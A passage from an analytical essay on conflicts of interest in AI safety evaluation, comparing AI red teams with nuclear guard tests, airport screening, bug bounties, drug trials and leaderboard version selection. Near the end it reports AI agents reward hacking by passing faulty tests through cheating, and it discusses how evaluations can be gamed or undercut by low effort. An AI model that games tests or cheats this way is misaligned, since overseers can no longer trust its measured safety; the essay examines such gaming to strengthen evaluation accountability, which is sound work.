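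Job security creates a more targeted pressure. Suppose an evaluator has $2 million in shares, and reporting a fault would delay a product and lower the share price by 1%. That costs the evaluator $20,000. Suppose reporting it would also raise the chance of losing a job worth $1 million in future pay by two percentage points. The expected cost of that is $20,000 as well. But everyone who holds shares bears the first loss, and the evaluator would bear it even if a colleague reported the fault instead. Only the person who speaks up bears the second. An evaluator who stays silent and hopes that somebody else will report the problem can avoid it altogether. (Credit-rating analysts, whose promotions researchers have compared with their ratings, provide better evidence on careers than AI companies do.)

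Until May 2024, OpenAI could use equity to discourage criticism even from former employees. Its exit papers threatened departing employees with the loss of equity they had already earned if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity, and the company dropped the terms after they became public. Like Anthropic's veto over METR's review, such a threat can discourage criticism even if it is never used.

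### Reporting lines and complaints

Korbak said the head of safety, the executive to whom OpenAI's leading risk researchers report, told him of his dismissal. Most companies work this way, and a head of safety may defend evaluators against the rest of the business. But if his account is accurate, evaluators who disagree with the head of safety about a result are disagreeing with someone who has power over their jobs.

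Senior evaluators have no guaranteed term either. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, the head of its Preparedness team, to work on AI reasoning, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, later left the team as well. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* notes that OpenAI announced neither change publicly. The moves may have been innocent, but outsiders have no chance to ask why a company replaced the person in charge of judging its risks if it doesn't announce the change.

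An employee who thinks a superior has buried a result needs another way to report it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows any employee to report a suspected breach of the framework under a separate policy on raising concerns. The 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised an anonymous channel to the Responsible Scaling Officer, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board for complaints about the officer. It also ruled out non-disparagement agreements that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. However, the officer also helps decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, so someone who objects to an assessment may first have to complain to a person who approved it.

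In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI staff and two people who had worked at Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "Right to Warn", according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles protecting whistleblowers and critics, including an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation.

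Some of this has since become law in California. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Companies may not retaliate against them for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who have authority over the employee or the power to deal with the problem. The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

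METR and other private evaluators are not among those recipients, so the Act protects an employee who tells the attorney general about a dangerous model but not one who tells METR. The Act is also meant for serious danger and breaches of the law, and much of what outside evaluators want to know is far less serious. A researcher who thinks a test was a bit too easy has nothing to report to the attorney general, but might well mention it informally to someone from METR.

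### Safety cases and who judges them

On 28 September, a few days before news of the dismissals broke, OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework for them. One of the guidelines' three parts covers investigations of misalignment incidents, the kind of work Korbak and Balesni had been doing.

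OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets rules for moving a model from research to use by staff and then to public release, with a review before each move. Some of the new controls leave little room for a conflict of interest. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), training now takes place without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, so stopping it doesn't require an employee to give a superior bad news.

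A safety case requires judgement, so it matters who writes it, who reviews it and who can overrule the reviewer. OpenAI's April 2025 framework came before the company's safety cases, so it establishes only the last of these with any certainty. It lets OpenAI's management overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group. If safety cases follow the same route, the author and the reviewer may be different people, but both will work for the management that wants the model released.

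Separating the author from the reviewer would still be worthwhile, because a second reader catches ordinary mistakes. If each independently misses 30% of problems, only 9% get past both. But if the same launch date leads both to overlook the same problems, 30% get through, and the second review adds confidence without catching anything more. Real cases will fall in between, and a reviewer whose pay and promotion do not depend on the launch would bring them closer to 9%.

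In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) doubts that safety cases would stop dangerous models even if outside auditors could halt development. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so reviewers will have to rely on "unprincipled judgements" while under great pressure to let work continue. Companies might then carry on as before, but with the reviewers' approval.

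This objection is even stronger when the reviewers are employees. It is harder for a manager to overrule a reviewer who can point to a clear standard that a model has failed than one who just finds the case unconvincing. Job security matters a great deal to a reviewer who has only their own judgment to rely on. Others can at least check a written case later, as METR did with Anthropic's survey, if the company lets them read it and its employees are willing to explain how they wrote it.

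## Security tests run by those who must pass them

Safety cases are new to AI companies, but governments have staged mock attacks on nuclear sites and airports for decades, and inspectors have investigated several tests that went wrong. Their reports describe in unusual detail how people behave when their employer's fee or contract depends on a test they also help run.

### A leaked exercise at a weapons plant

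The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium. On 26 June 2003 its guards defended it against four simulated attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two. When they won all four, the site manager became suspicious and asked the inspector general of the US Department of Energy (DOE) to investigate.

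The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) reports that two guards due to take part in a test had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected what they did or what they told others. But when the inspectors watched the simulations, they saw that certain events would give away which attack was under way. After the first attack, word also spread among the lower ranks about the order of the other three. The inspectors called the results "tainted" and concluded that nobody should rely on them.

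The inspectors then interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described similar practices going back to the mid-1980s. By their account, managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would choose, replaced weaker guards with better-prepared ones, and kept six or seven extra armed guards on standby. Some witnesses said guards had disabled the sensors that recorded simulated hits. The inspectors found this testimony credible but had no documents to support or refute it.

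Witnesses named two employees of Wackenhut, the guard contractor since 2000, and both denied leaking anything. The two pointed out that guards train hardest for a site's weakest points, which tests also target, so ordinary training could look like a leak to a guard who didn't know the reason for it. That is plausible, and it makes such cheating hard to prove. However, several companies had held the contract since the mid-1980s, and if the witnesses were right, the cheating continued through every change of contractor.

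Wackenhut helped plan the tests that its guards took, and part of its fee depended on how DOE rated its performance. The inspectors asked DOE to consider whether one contractor should both plan the tests and supply the guards. They also wanted stronger barriers between the planners and the guards. The site manager had noticed the problem only because the guards won four tests when simulations had predicted fewer wins. If the simulations had predicted four, the same leak would probably have gone unnoticed.

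Another security test was compromised in 2012, a month after intruders broke into Y-12. An inspector riding in a guard officer's patrol vehicle found a copy of the written test that guards were to take the next day. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* (2012), the inspector's own office had sent the test to the company operating the site for an accuracy check. That company passed it to the guard contractor, where supervisors handed it out with the answers as a training aid. They all said they had not meant to cheat. The inspector general doubted this but had no direct evidence against it.

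The 2012 leak began when the testers made a sensible request for a reader who understood the site. Federal officials often lacked that detailed knowledge, and the people who had it worked for the companies being tested.

### Hiring the guards' employer to attack

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees America's commercial nuclear power plants, tests their guards with exercises in which a mock attack force tries to reach and damage vital equipment. Before 2004 the attackers were often guards from the same plant or another one, and some were not very good at attacking. In December 2003 the commissioners decided that the industry should supply a trained team. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, gave the contract to Wackenhut in June 2004.

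Wackenhut already guarded about half of the plants. In July, the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, called this a "blatant conflict of interest" in a letter to the NRC's chairman. Wells (2004), in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, testified to a House subcommittee for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the company's ties to the industry raised questions about the attackers' independence. He also reminded the subcommittee of Y-12. Christopher Shays, a Republican congressman, said the arrangement raised "legitimate concerns" about the integrity of the exercises, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Wackenhut's Nuclear Security Contract Questioned by Members of Congress, GAO*. The obvious fear was that Wackenhut's attackers would go easy on its guards, but an NRC official also wondered whether they would attack its competitors'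 plants more aggressively.

The NRC (2004) replied to POGO that its own staff designed, ran and judged the exercises, and that NRC staff and contractors would watch the attackers throughout. The industry had also promised that the attackers' manager would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive, that the team would include guards from sites protected by competitors, and that nobody would attack their own plant. In a public response in October, the NRC (2004) added that it could set up an attack force under its own contract if the industry's proved inadequate.

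Two years later, a review by the NRC's inspector general, *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006), described the precautions as reasonable. The inspector general's investigators saw nothing irregular at the three exercises they attended. But the promises were voluntary, and the NRC had no authority to enforce them. The trade association could check two of them against the team's roster. For the third, the reporting line, it had to rely on the chief executive's word, although an NRC official visited Wackenhut and looked at its organisation chart. In March 2006 the manager whose role was to keep the attackers separate from the guards moved to another job at Wackenhut.

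The inspector general also found that the NRC's staff had left a workable alternative out of the written options they gave the commissioners. DOE had offered to supply attackers, probably from a Wackenhut subsidiary that guarded no power plants.

Three clean exercises are weak evidence, because an attacker who holds back slightly is hard to tell from one who performs badly. The NRC's control over the targets and the verdict was probably the strongest safeguard, since it did not depend on Wackenhut's goodwill. The separate reporting line was weaker, because both managers now answered to a chief executive who wanted to keep the guard contracts as well as the attack contract.

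Since 2005, Congress has required the NRC to mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence an exercise, as far as the NRC considers necessary. The NRC must also ensure that plants correct serious defects in their guards' performance (U.S. Code, 2014).

In April 2026 the NRC decided to give up much of its control. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records that, after the current three-year inspection cycle, the NRC will observe exercises that the plants conduct themselves, and that it will stop labelling the outcomes "effective" or "ineffective". Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended the changes in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He argued that the scenarios will be more realistic because operators know their plants better than the NRC does, and that both sides learn more when the exercises are not scored.

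In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Edwin Lyman, a critic of the industry, likened the future exercises, which plants will run themselves, to professional wrestling. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had acknowledged in a background paper that its three main safeguards against conflicts of interest (independent attackers, standard equipment and scenarios written by its own staff) do not apply when plants run the exercises. It also wrote that exercises still reveal weaknesses that inspectors can't readily see in written plans.

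Groom has a point about the labels, because guards have less reason to cheat on a test that nobody can fail. But without a verdict it is harder to tell which plants are getting worse, and the commissioners want the NRC to step in promptly if performance declines.

### Airport tests that nobody had to act on

After the 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a red team of four to eight people to test airport security covertly. Its members worked for the regulator, while the screeners worked for the airlines' contractors, so the red team did not have Wackenhut's conflict of interest. The team hid its dummy bombs as a terrorist might. The FAA's local offices ran separate tests under standard rules, which were meant to be fair to the airlines and made the dummy bombs easy to see.

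Bogdan Dzakovic joined the FAA's red team in 1995. After the attacks of September 2001, he complained that FAA managers had suppressed the team's findings to protect the airlines. He said they had told the team not to return to airports that did especially badly, and had ordered it to warn local FAA offices before testing explosives-detection machines.

The Transportation Department's inspector general investigated and found no evidence of a cover-up (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2002). The manager had ordered the advance warnings, but said he did so because the team kept arriving to find machines out of service. The failure rate was slightly higher after the warnings began, which is hard to reconcile with a plot to improve the results.

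Dzakovic was right on the more important point, that the red team had reported high failure rates throughout its existence without any lasting improvement in airport security. FAA headquarters sent some letters and fines but didn't track whether anyone had fixed the problems, and it often failed to tell local offices what it had asked the airlines to correct. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel (2003), which handles federal whistleblowers' disclosures, concluded that the investigation had upheld the crux of his complaint and that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the programme and created "a substantial and specific danger to public safety". The Office also criticised the government for not identifying anyone responsible.

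Part of the problem was that the FAA could fine an airline only on the basis of a test that followed standard criteria known to the screening contractors. The red team's tests were harder and more realistic and went beyond those criteria, so the FAA considered them unsuitable for enforcement, and they mostly led to reports rather than penalties.

Tests in Frankfurt in 1996 illustrate how a second interest can also favour bad results. Screeners missed the dummy bomb in all 31 suitcases the red team used, and the FAA ended the tests well short of the planned 60. Dzakovic saw this as part of the cover-up. According to the inspector general, the FAA had expected poor results and wanted them to persuade Congress to pay for better machines. Dzakovic instead blamed inattentive screeners, a possibility that an agency hoping for money for machines had little reason to investigate.

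The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) took over airport screening after 2001. In 2015 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, whose office is separate from the TSA, covertly tested its screeners. ABC News reported that they failed 67 of 70 tests, and Techdirt's *TSA* gives the rate as 96%. The official results are classified, so outsiders don't know how the testers chose the airports or how difficult the tests were. Even if the 70 tests were a random sample, the true failure rate could be from about 88% to 98%. The figure also measures how often screeners missed testers who were trying to beat them, not how often they miss prohibited items that travellers have forgotten about.

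In a later round that year, the testers had no special knowledge or training, and the inspector general, John Roth, still called the results "disappointing and troubling". This suggests that the earlier results were not simply due to unusually skilled testers.

The TSA already knew about the problem. Defense Daily quotes Roth telling Congress that the agency's own covert tests had produced results similar to those of the independent tests. But the TSA's acting head lost his job after the independent results became public, The Washington Times (2015) reported. Roth told senators he was hopeful that the TSA's days of "sweeping its problems under the rug" were ending.

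### Laboratories that the vendor chooses

Software companies face a similar problem when they must convince customers that a product is secure. Many governments recognise the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. The vendor sets out what the product should protect against, often starting from a standard template, then chooses a licensed laboratory and pays it to check the product. A national authority reviews the laboratory's work before issuing a certificate.

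Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, criticised letting vendors choose who tests their products in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001). He argued that a vendor will shop around for the laboratory that offers the easiest evaluation, perhaps by asking fewer questions or finishing sooner. A strict laboratory can lose its next customer straight away, while a lax one can lose its licence only if the authority notices the lax work and is willing to punish it.

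In 2008 Anderson and two Cambridge colleagues, Saar Drimer and Steven Murdoch, examined two models of card-payment terminal widely used in British shops. Neither adequately protected customers' card details and PINs. The banks' trade body had described such terminals as evaluated under the Common Criteria, but the national authority had never certified them. A shopkeeper could hardly have known that "evaluated" and "certified" meant different things. Somebody had paid for private evaluations, and the reports were confidential.

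Anderson's evidence comes from cases he encountered in his own work. He did not compare laboratories chosen by vendors with those chosen by others, so the cases can't show how many flaws get through because vendors choose the laboratory. A stricter laboratory might also have missed the flaws in the terminals, particularly if its instructions did not cover the relevant kind of attack.

### Paying for each flaw

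A bug bounty reverses the incentive to overlook flaws, because the company pays hunters only for flaws it can confirm. The company can also recruit hundreds of hunters without employing them.

Bounties are better at finding some flaws than others. In a hypothetical example, an easy flaw takes 10 hours to find and pays $1,000, or $100 an hour. A deep flaw takes 500 hours, with a 20% chance of success, and pays $50,000, or an expected $20 an hour. A hunter who depends on the income will look for easy flaws. The company would have to offer $250,000 for the deep flaw to match the easy one's expected hourly pay. Hunters also can't usually see a company's internal systems, and most programmes pay little for a general design weakness that nobody has yet turned into a working attack.

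A bug bounty doesn't pay anyone to report that a careful search found nothing. A month without reports could mean that the product is secure, or that the bounty hunters have moved on to better bounties elsewhere. These outsiders may be under no pressure to reassure the company, but their silence is still poor evidence of safety.

Hunters can exploit the payments too. Some split one flaw into several reports or exaggerate its severity. Others submit many worthless reports, hoping to be paid for one. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer project curl, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of poor reports, many written with AI. In 2022 HackerOne, which runs bounties for other companies, dismissed an employee who had copied hunters' reports and submitted them to collect rewards himself.

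Companies can also abuse bounties, because they decide which products are in scope, how serious a flaw is and whether whoever found it may talk about it. After hackers stole data on about 57 million Uber riders and drivers in 2016, the company's security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay them $100,000 through its bounty programme. The hackers signed confidentiality agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a crime.

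Anthropic's goal is an in-house red-teaming method that outperforms its bounty hunters. A company could meet such a goal without improving the method by cutting prizes until the best hunters left, though nothing suggests that Anthropic would do this. The comparison is more informative if the company also publishes what it paid the hunters and how much time they spent.

### What carries over to AI red teams

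Advance knowledge of an AI test can spoil it even if nobody intends to cheat. Engineers who know which harmful requests a red team will try can train the model to refuse those requests, just as guards who know which wall will be attacked can practise defending it. GPT-6 Astra's high refusal rate on OpenAI's cyber-misuse tests is stronger evidence if the people who trained the safeguards had never seen the tests. Keeping the tests from them is difficult because the people who best understand a model's weak spots are often the ones who built it, so red teams want their help. The same problem caused trouble at Y-12 in 2012.

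An AI company that employs its own red team is in much the same position as Wackenhut. Separate reporting lines help only up to the executive they share. The NRC's better safeguard was to choose the targets and judge the results itself. AI companies could copy it by letting a third-party evaluator choose what an in-house red team attacks and decide whether the attack succeeded. The tests would still benefit from the team's inside knowledge of the model.

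The FAA's red team was independent and skilled but still changed little. Safety depends on the share of problems that somebody fixes. In a hypothetical example, a realistic test finds 90% of problems and the company fixes 10% of those, which removes 9% of all problems. A less realistic test finds only 40%, but the company fixes 80% of those, which removes 32%.

Safety frameworks attach consequences to some findings, but an imaginative red team may find a problem that doesn't correspond to any capability threshold, just as the FAA's team found weaknesses that the agency's enforcement rules did not cover. Executives can then acknowledge the finding and release the model without fixing the problem. Requiring someone to answer every serious finding in writing, with a date for the repair, would make that harder. So would publishing unresolved findings, provided this didn't help attackers.

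The comparison with guards works well for tests of an AI model's safeguards, but it fails for tests of dangerous capabilities. Guards look good when they score well, so to fake a good result they have to do something extra, such as studying the plan or tampering with a sensor, and a colleague may see them do it. In a test of whether a model could help build a weapon, the reassuring result is a low score, which an evaluator can get by doing less. If Anthropic had never tried the experimental scaffold on Claude Opus 4.6's coding test, the score would have been lower, and an inspector would have had no tampering to find.

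## Drug trials paid for by the manufacturer, and registration

An AI company can get a reassuring result by testing less, whereas a drug company has to run many tests but can make its drug look better by publishing only some of them. Medical researchers have been able to measure this bias in detail because several sponsors often test the same drug and outsiders can compare the US regulator's files with published journal articles.

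### Why the manufacturer runs the trials

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, it must convince the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug works. For an antidepressant, the FDA recommends three to five controlled trials, which compare patients on the drug with patients on a placebo or an established treatment. Few besides the manufacturer would pay for such expensive trials. A late-stage trial costs $35 million on average, and industry pays for about 70% of trials, according to *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024).

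The company also needs the trials to succeed, because developing an approved drug can cost $2.6 billion. After approval, the company often runs more trials, partly to give its sales staff something to show doctors. Oostrom quotes Merck's chief scientist, who called a trial of the painkiller Vioxx one of the company's "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant".

An AI company that tests its own model before release is in a similar position, except that no American regulator has to approve the model.

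### The same drugs with different sponsors

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane review of medical evidence that Lundh and colleagues updated in 2017, pools 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored trials of drugs and devices with other trials. It reports that sponsored trials were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 out of 100 independent trials found that a product worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

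In the six papers that checked, the conclusions of sponsored trials also agreed with their own results 17% less often than those of other trials. This is evidence of spin, or describing a result more favourably than the numbers justify. But Cochrane's standard checks for bias did not explain the gap in results. Sponsored trials did about as well as others on most of these checks, so a reader who checked a sponsored trial against them would probably find nothing wrong.

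One innocent explanation for the gap is that companies may pay for trials of better drugs. The same explanation could apply to the results in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*. Among those trials, 92% of those funded by industry alone favoured the sponsor, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding, but the two groups tested different treatments.

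Oostrom avoided this problem by comparing trials of the same pairs of psychiatric drugs. For example, Wyeth alone funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding.

She compared the gap between two treatments in sponsored trials with the gap in other trials of the same two. When the maker of the antidepressant paroxetine was involved, 47% of patients on the drug responded and 31% of those on a placebo did, a gap of 16 percentage points. In other trials the figures were 25% and 23%, a gap of 2 points. (Patients on a placebo also did better in the sponsored trials, which is why comparing the paroxetine figures alone would have been misleading.)

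Across the 509 published trials Oostrom analyzed, a drug's advantage over the comparison treatment was about 49% larger when its manufacturer was involved. The effect was even larger when she compared only industry-funded trials with one another, where two companies might want opposite results. It was smaller when she gave more weight to larger trials, and it was not statistically significant for antipsychotics alone.

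Because Oostrom compared trials of the same pair of drugs, the choice of competitor can't explain her result. But she also found that sponsors tend to test their drugs against weaker competitors, which probably accounts for some of the gap in Cochrane's review. Differences in dose, length of trial and type of patient explained almost none of her effect, although sponsors may have made other choices she couldn't observe.

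Selective publication explained much more. Sponsored trials were more likely to be published in a journal if the sponsor's drug did well, while for other trials the link was weak. Oostrom had results for only 23% of 163 registered antidepressant trials, which suggests that sponsors and researchers run about four trials for each one that readers see. She assumed the missing trials resemble the unpublished ones she found. If only the unpublished trials in her sample each stand for four, including the missing trials would shrink the sponsorship effect by about half. If every trial in her sample stands for four, the effect would shrink by about 90%.

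### Comparing the journals with the FDA's files

For trials that companies submit for approval, the FDA has the results that are missing from journals. A company must register these trials with the FDA in advance and state how it will collect and analyse the data. It later hands over the raw data, and the FDA's statisticians check the analysis. The company therefore can't hide a failed trial from the FDA, but it doesn't have to publish the trial in a journal.

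*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the published articles. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 it had judged negative or questionable, 22 were never published, 11 were published as if they were positive, and only three were published in line with the FDA's judgment. A doctor who read every article would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA had judged only 51% positive.

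Each of the 11 misleading articles reported a trial that had failed on its primary outcome, the main measure its planners had chosen in advance. Nine of the articles left that result out, and two gave more prominence to a better one. The drugs did beat placebos in the complete files, but the average benefit reported in the journals was 32% larger than the benefit in those files.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had held back unfavourable results or journals had rejected them. Oostrom's results make it unlikely that journals were solely responsible, because editors who wanted exciting results should have favoured them in unsponsored trials too.

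Reporting has since improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in an update with the same main title, found that journals had accurately reported 7 of 15 negative trials of newer antidepressants, up from 3 of 36 in the earlier study. However, journals had accurately reported all 15 positive trials.

### What registration changed

A 1997 US law led to the creation of ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry. Researchers record a trial's purpose, design and outcome measures there, so outsiders can later check whether the results went unreported or the main outcome changed. From July 2005, a group of leading medical journals refused to publish new trials unless researchers had registered them before enrolling patients.

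*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later. Investigators registered all of the later trials before publication but none of the earlier ones.

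Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If their investigators had been free to present that measure as the main one, as many as 14 of the 25 trials (56%) could have reported success, almost the same share as before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin did not claim that registration had caused the decline, and they considered several other explanations. About 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods, so the later trials did not face tougher comparisons. Industry had contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, so it had not withdrawn either. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to add anything, and the institute had become more involved in designing the trials.

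The dates are another reason for caution, because 12 of the 25 later trials had started before 1997. Their investigators must have registered them partway through, and the study establishes only that they did so before publication. The samples are also small. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 very large trials and found that 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome, which suggests that the 57% was unusually high and the 8% unusually low.

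Oostrom's data provide a more direct test of whether registration reduces a sponsor's influence. The sponsorship effect was 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in later ones, a fall of 70%. Congress also passed a law in 2007 that required companies to report results, and attitudes were changing, so registration can't account for the whole fall. Still, two studies with different weaknesses both suggest that registration helped, and the mechanism is easy to understand.

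Registration works only if somebody compares the registered plan with the published article. In late 2015 a team at Oxford did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks, and found discrepancies in 58 of the 67 (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019, *COMPare*). The articles correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary outcomes specified in advance. They also added 365 outcomes without labelling them as new.

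The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every one they received. All five journals had publicly endorsed the reporting rules that the letters cited.

Goldacre and colleagues did not try to establish motives, and many of the discrepancies were probably careless mistakes. Checking a trial took one to seven hours, which is very little work compared with running one, but the journals had not done it.

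Registration also doesn't stop a company from testing its drug against a weak competitor, because the company can register that comparison, follow the plan exactly and publish everything. An AI company could similarly register an easy test.

### Ten safety measures and no progress

Suppose a company compares a new model with the previous one on ten independent safety measures, and the new model is no safer on any of them. It calls an improvement significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce so large an improvement one time in twenty. The probability that at least one measure improves significantly is

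1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

If nothing has improved, a company that tests ten independent measures at the 5% level has a 40% chance of at least one false success that it could announce as progress. With twenty measures, the chance is 64%. If the company names one main measure in advance, the chance stays at 5%. It could also keep all ten and require each to pass at the 0.5% level, which brings the chance back to about 5%.

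(This assumes that the 5% refers to improvements only. If it covers changes in both directions, the 40% becomes 22%. Measures that tend to rise and fall together also lower the figure.)

Readers can make the same correction without registration if they see all ten results, but not if they see only the one that improved, and in that case they may not know that the other nine exist.

AI companies can run a test thousands of times, so chance is a smaller problem for them than for a drug company with 150 patients. But a new model often has real safety improvements in some areas and real declines in others. GPT-6 Astra refused more harmful requests than its predecessor but was harder to monitor. OpenAI reported both results, though no registered plan required it to. A company that wanted only good news could always report just the measures that improved, and a stricter significance level would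 not prevent this.

### Testing 27 models and publishing one

The best-documented case of selective reporting in AI concerns quality rather than safety. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model there. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The leaderboard published scores only for models that companies released.

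The best of several scores is usually too high, even if the models are equally good, because chance probably helped raise it. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of another model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

In a simulation, choosing the best of 20 versions added about 50 points. A summary box in the paper still has a different figure, 100 points from ten versions. As the researchers disclosed, many of them worked for Cohere, which has models on the leaderboard and began the study after noticing that one appeared less often than its rivals.

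Arena, the organisation that runs the leaderboard, disputed much of the paper. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and let any company test as many versions as capacity allowed. It called the spread of scores in the simulation arbitrary and pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. It estimated that testing 50 versions would add about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that this advantage would then disappear as people voted on the released model. It also argued that helping companies find their best model is good.

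Arena is right that the two identical copies differed only by chance, but a company that chooses the higher score benefits from that chance. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way, or a standard deviation of roughly 10.5. The highest of 27 independent scores is on average about two standard deviations above the true value, so a company that entered 27 identical copies could expect to gain about 21 points. More votes would reduce the margin and therefore the gain, which fits Arena's lower figure.

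The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response did not address the incentive to enter dozens of models and keep only the best score. Arena later promised to label a released model's score "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 new votes, if the company had tested more than ten versions at once.

New votes correct the part of a leaderboard score that came from luck, but they don't correct for a company choosing the version that best suits the leaderboard's voters, who may not want what other users want. A safety result in a launch announcement usually gets no new data to correct it. If a company tested 27 versions for safety and published the best result, the published score would stay inflated by luck until somebody repeated the test. There is no public evidence that any company has done this, but a reader of an ordinary announcement can't rule it out,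 because companies rarely disclose how many versions they tested.

### Thresholds that a company can rewrite

Safety frameworks partly serve the same purpose as a trial registry. A company publishes a capability threshold before it has a model that might cross it, so it can't quietly choose a convenient one after the tests. But it can still rewrite the framework, and Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February and July 2026.

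The largest change was the February rewrite. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Many of its safety plans became nonbinding public goals.

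Anthropic gave three reasons. First, the thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are out before they end. Second, governments had been slow to act. Third, no single company could meet some of the strictest requirements, such as keeping a model safe from the best-equipped state hackers. Anthropic added that it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

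Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous.

Anthropic's reasons are plausible, and nobody benefits when a company sticks to a threshold it can't measure. But Anthropic made the change when its models were already close to some of the thresholds. A medical researcher who changed a trial's main outcome as the results came in might have equally good reasons, but other doctors would still be more suspicious of the result.

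A smaller revision in April shows how much can depend on wording. One threshold concerned AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers had pointed out that this could mean doubling the pace of AI progress or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic specified the pace of progress and said the clarification did not significantly change the policy. Doubling the pace is probably harder, since progress also depends on computing power, and more productive researchers don't automatically get more of it.

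Anthropic publishes each new version of its framework with the reasons for it, and usually with the changes marked. Goldacre and colleagues counted a change to a medical trial as correctly reported if the researchers openly declared it. A framework like this is therefore a fairly good record of changes, even though it is a weak commitment. The commitment would be stronger if a revised threshold applied only to models the company had not yet begun to test, or if the company reported the next few results under both the old and new wording.

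Setting a threshold also leaves most of the testing undecided. In 2024 Anthropic replaced the autonomy tests named in its policy with others that it considered better, and disclosed the change afterwards. When it surveyed staff about Claude Opus 4.6, it had a threshold but hadn't specified which answers would rule out the model having reached it. A drug trial with a plan this loose would give its sponsor a lot of freedom.

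### What a registered safety evaluation would fix

Registration is practical in AI research. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), written by a single author at Harvard Business School, describes 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating. Most agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted then cheated too, although agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

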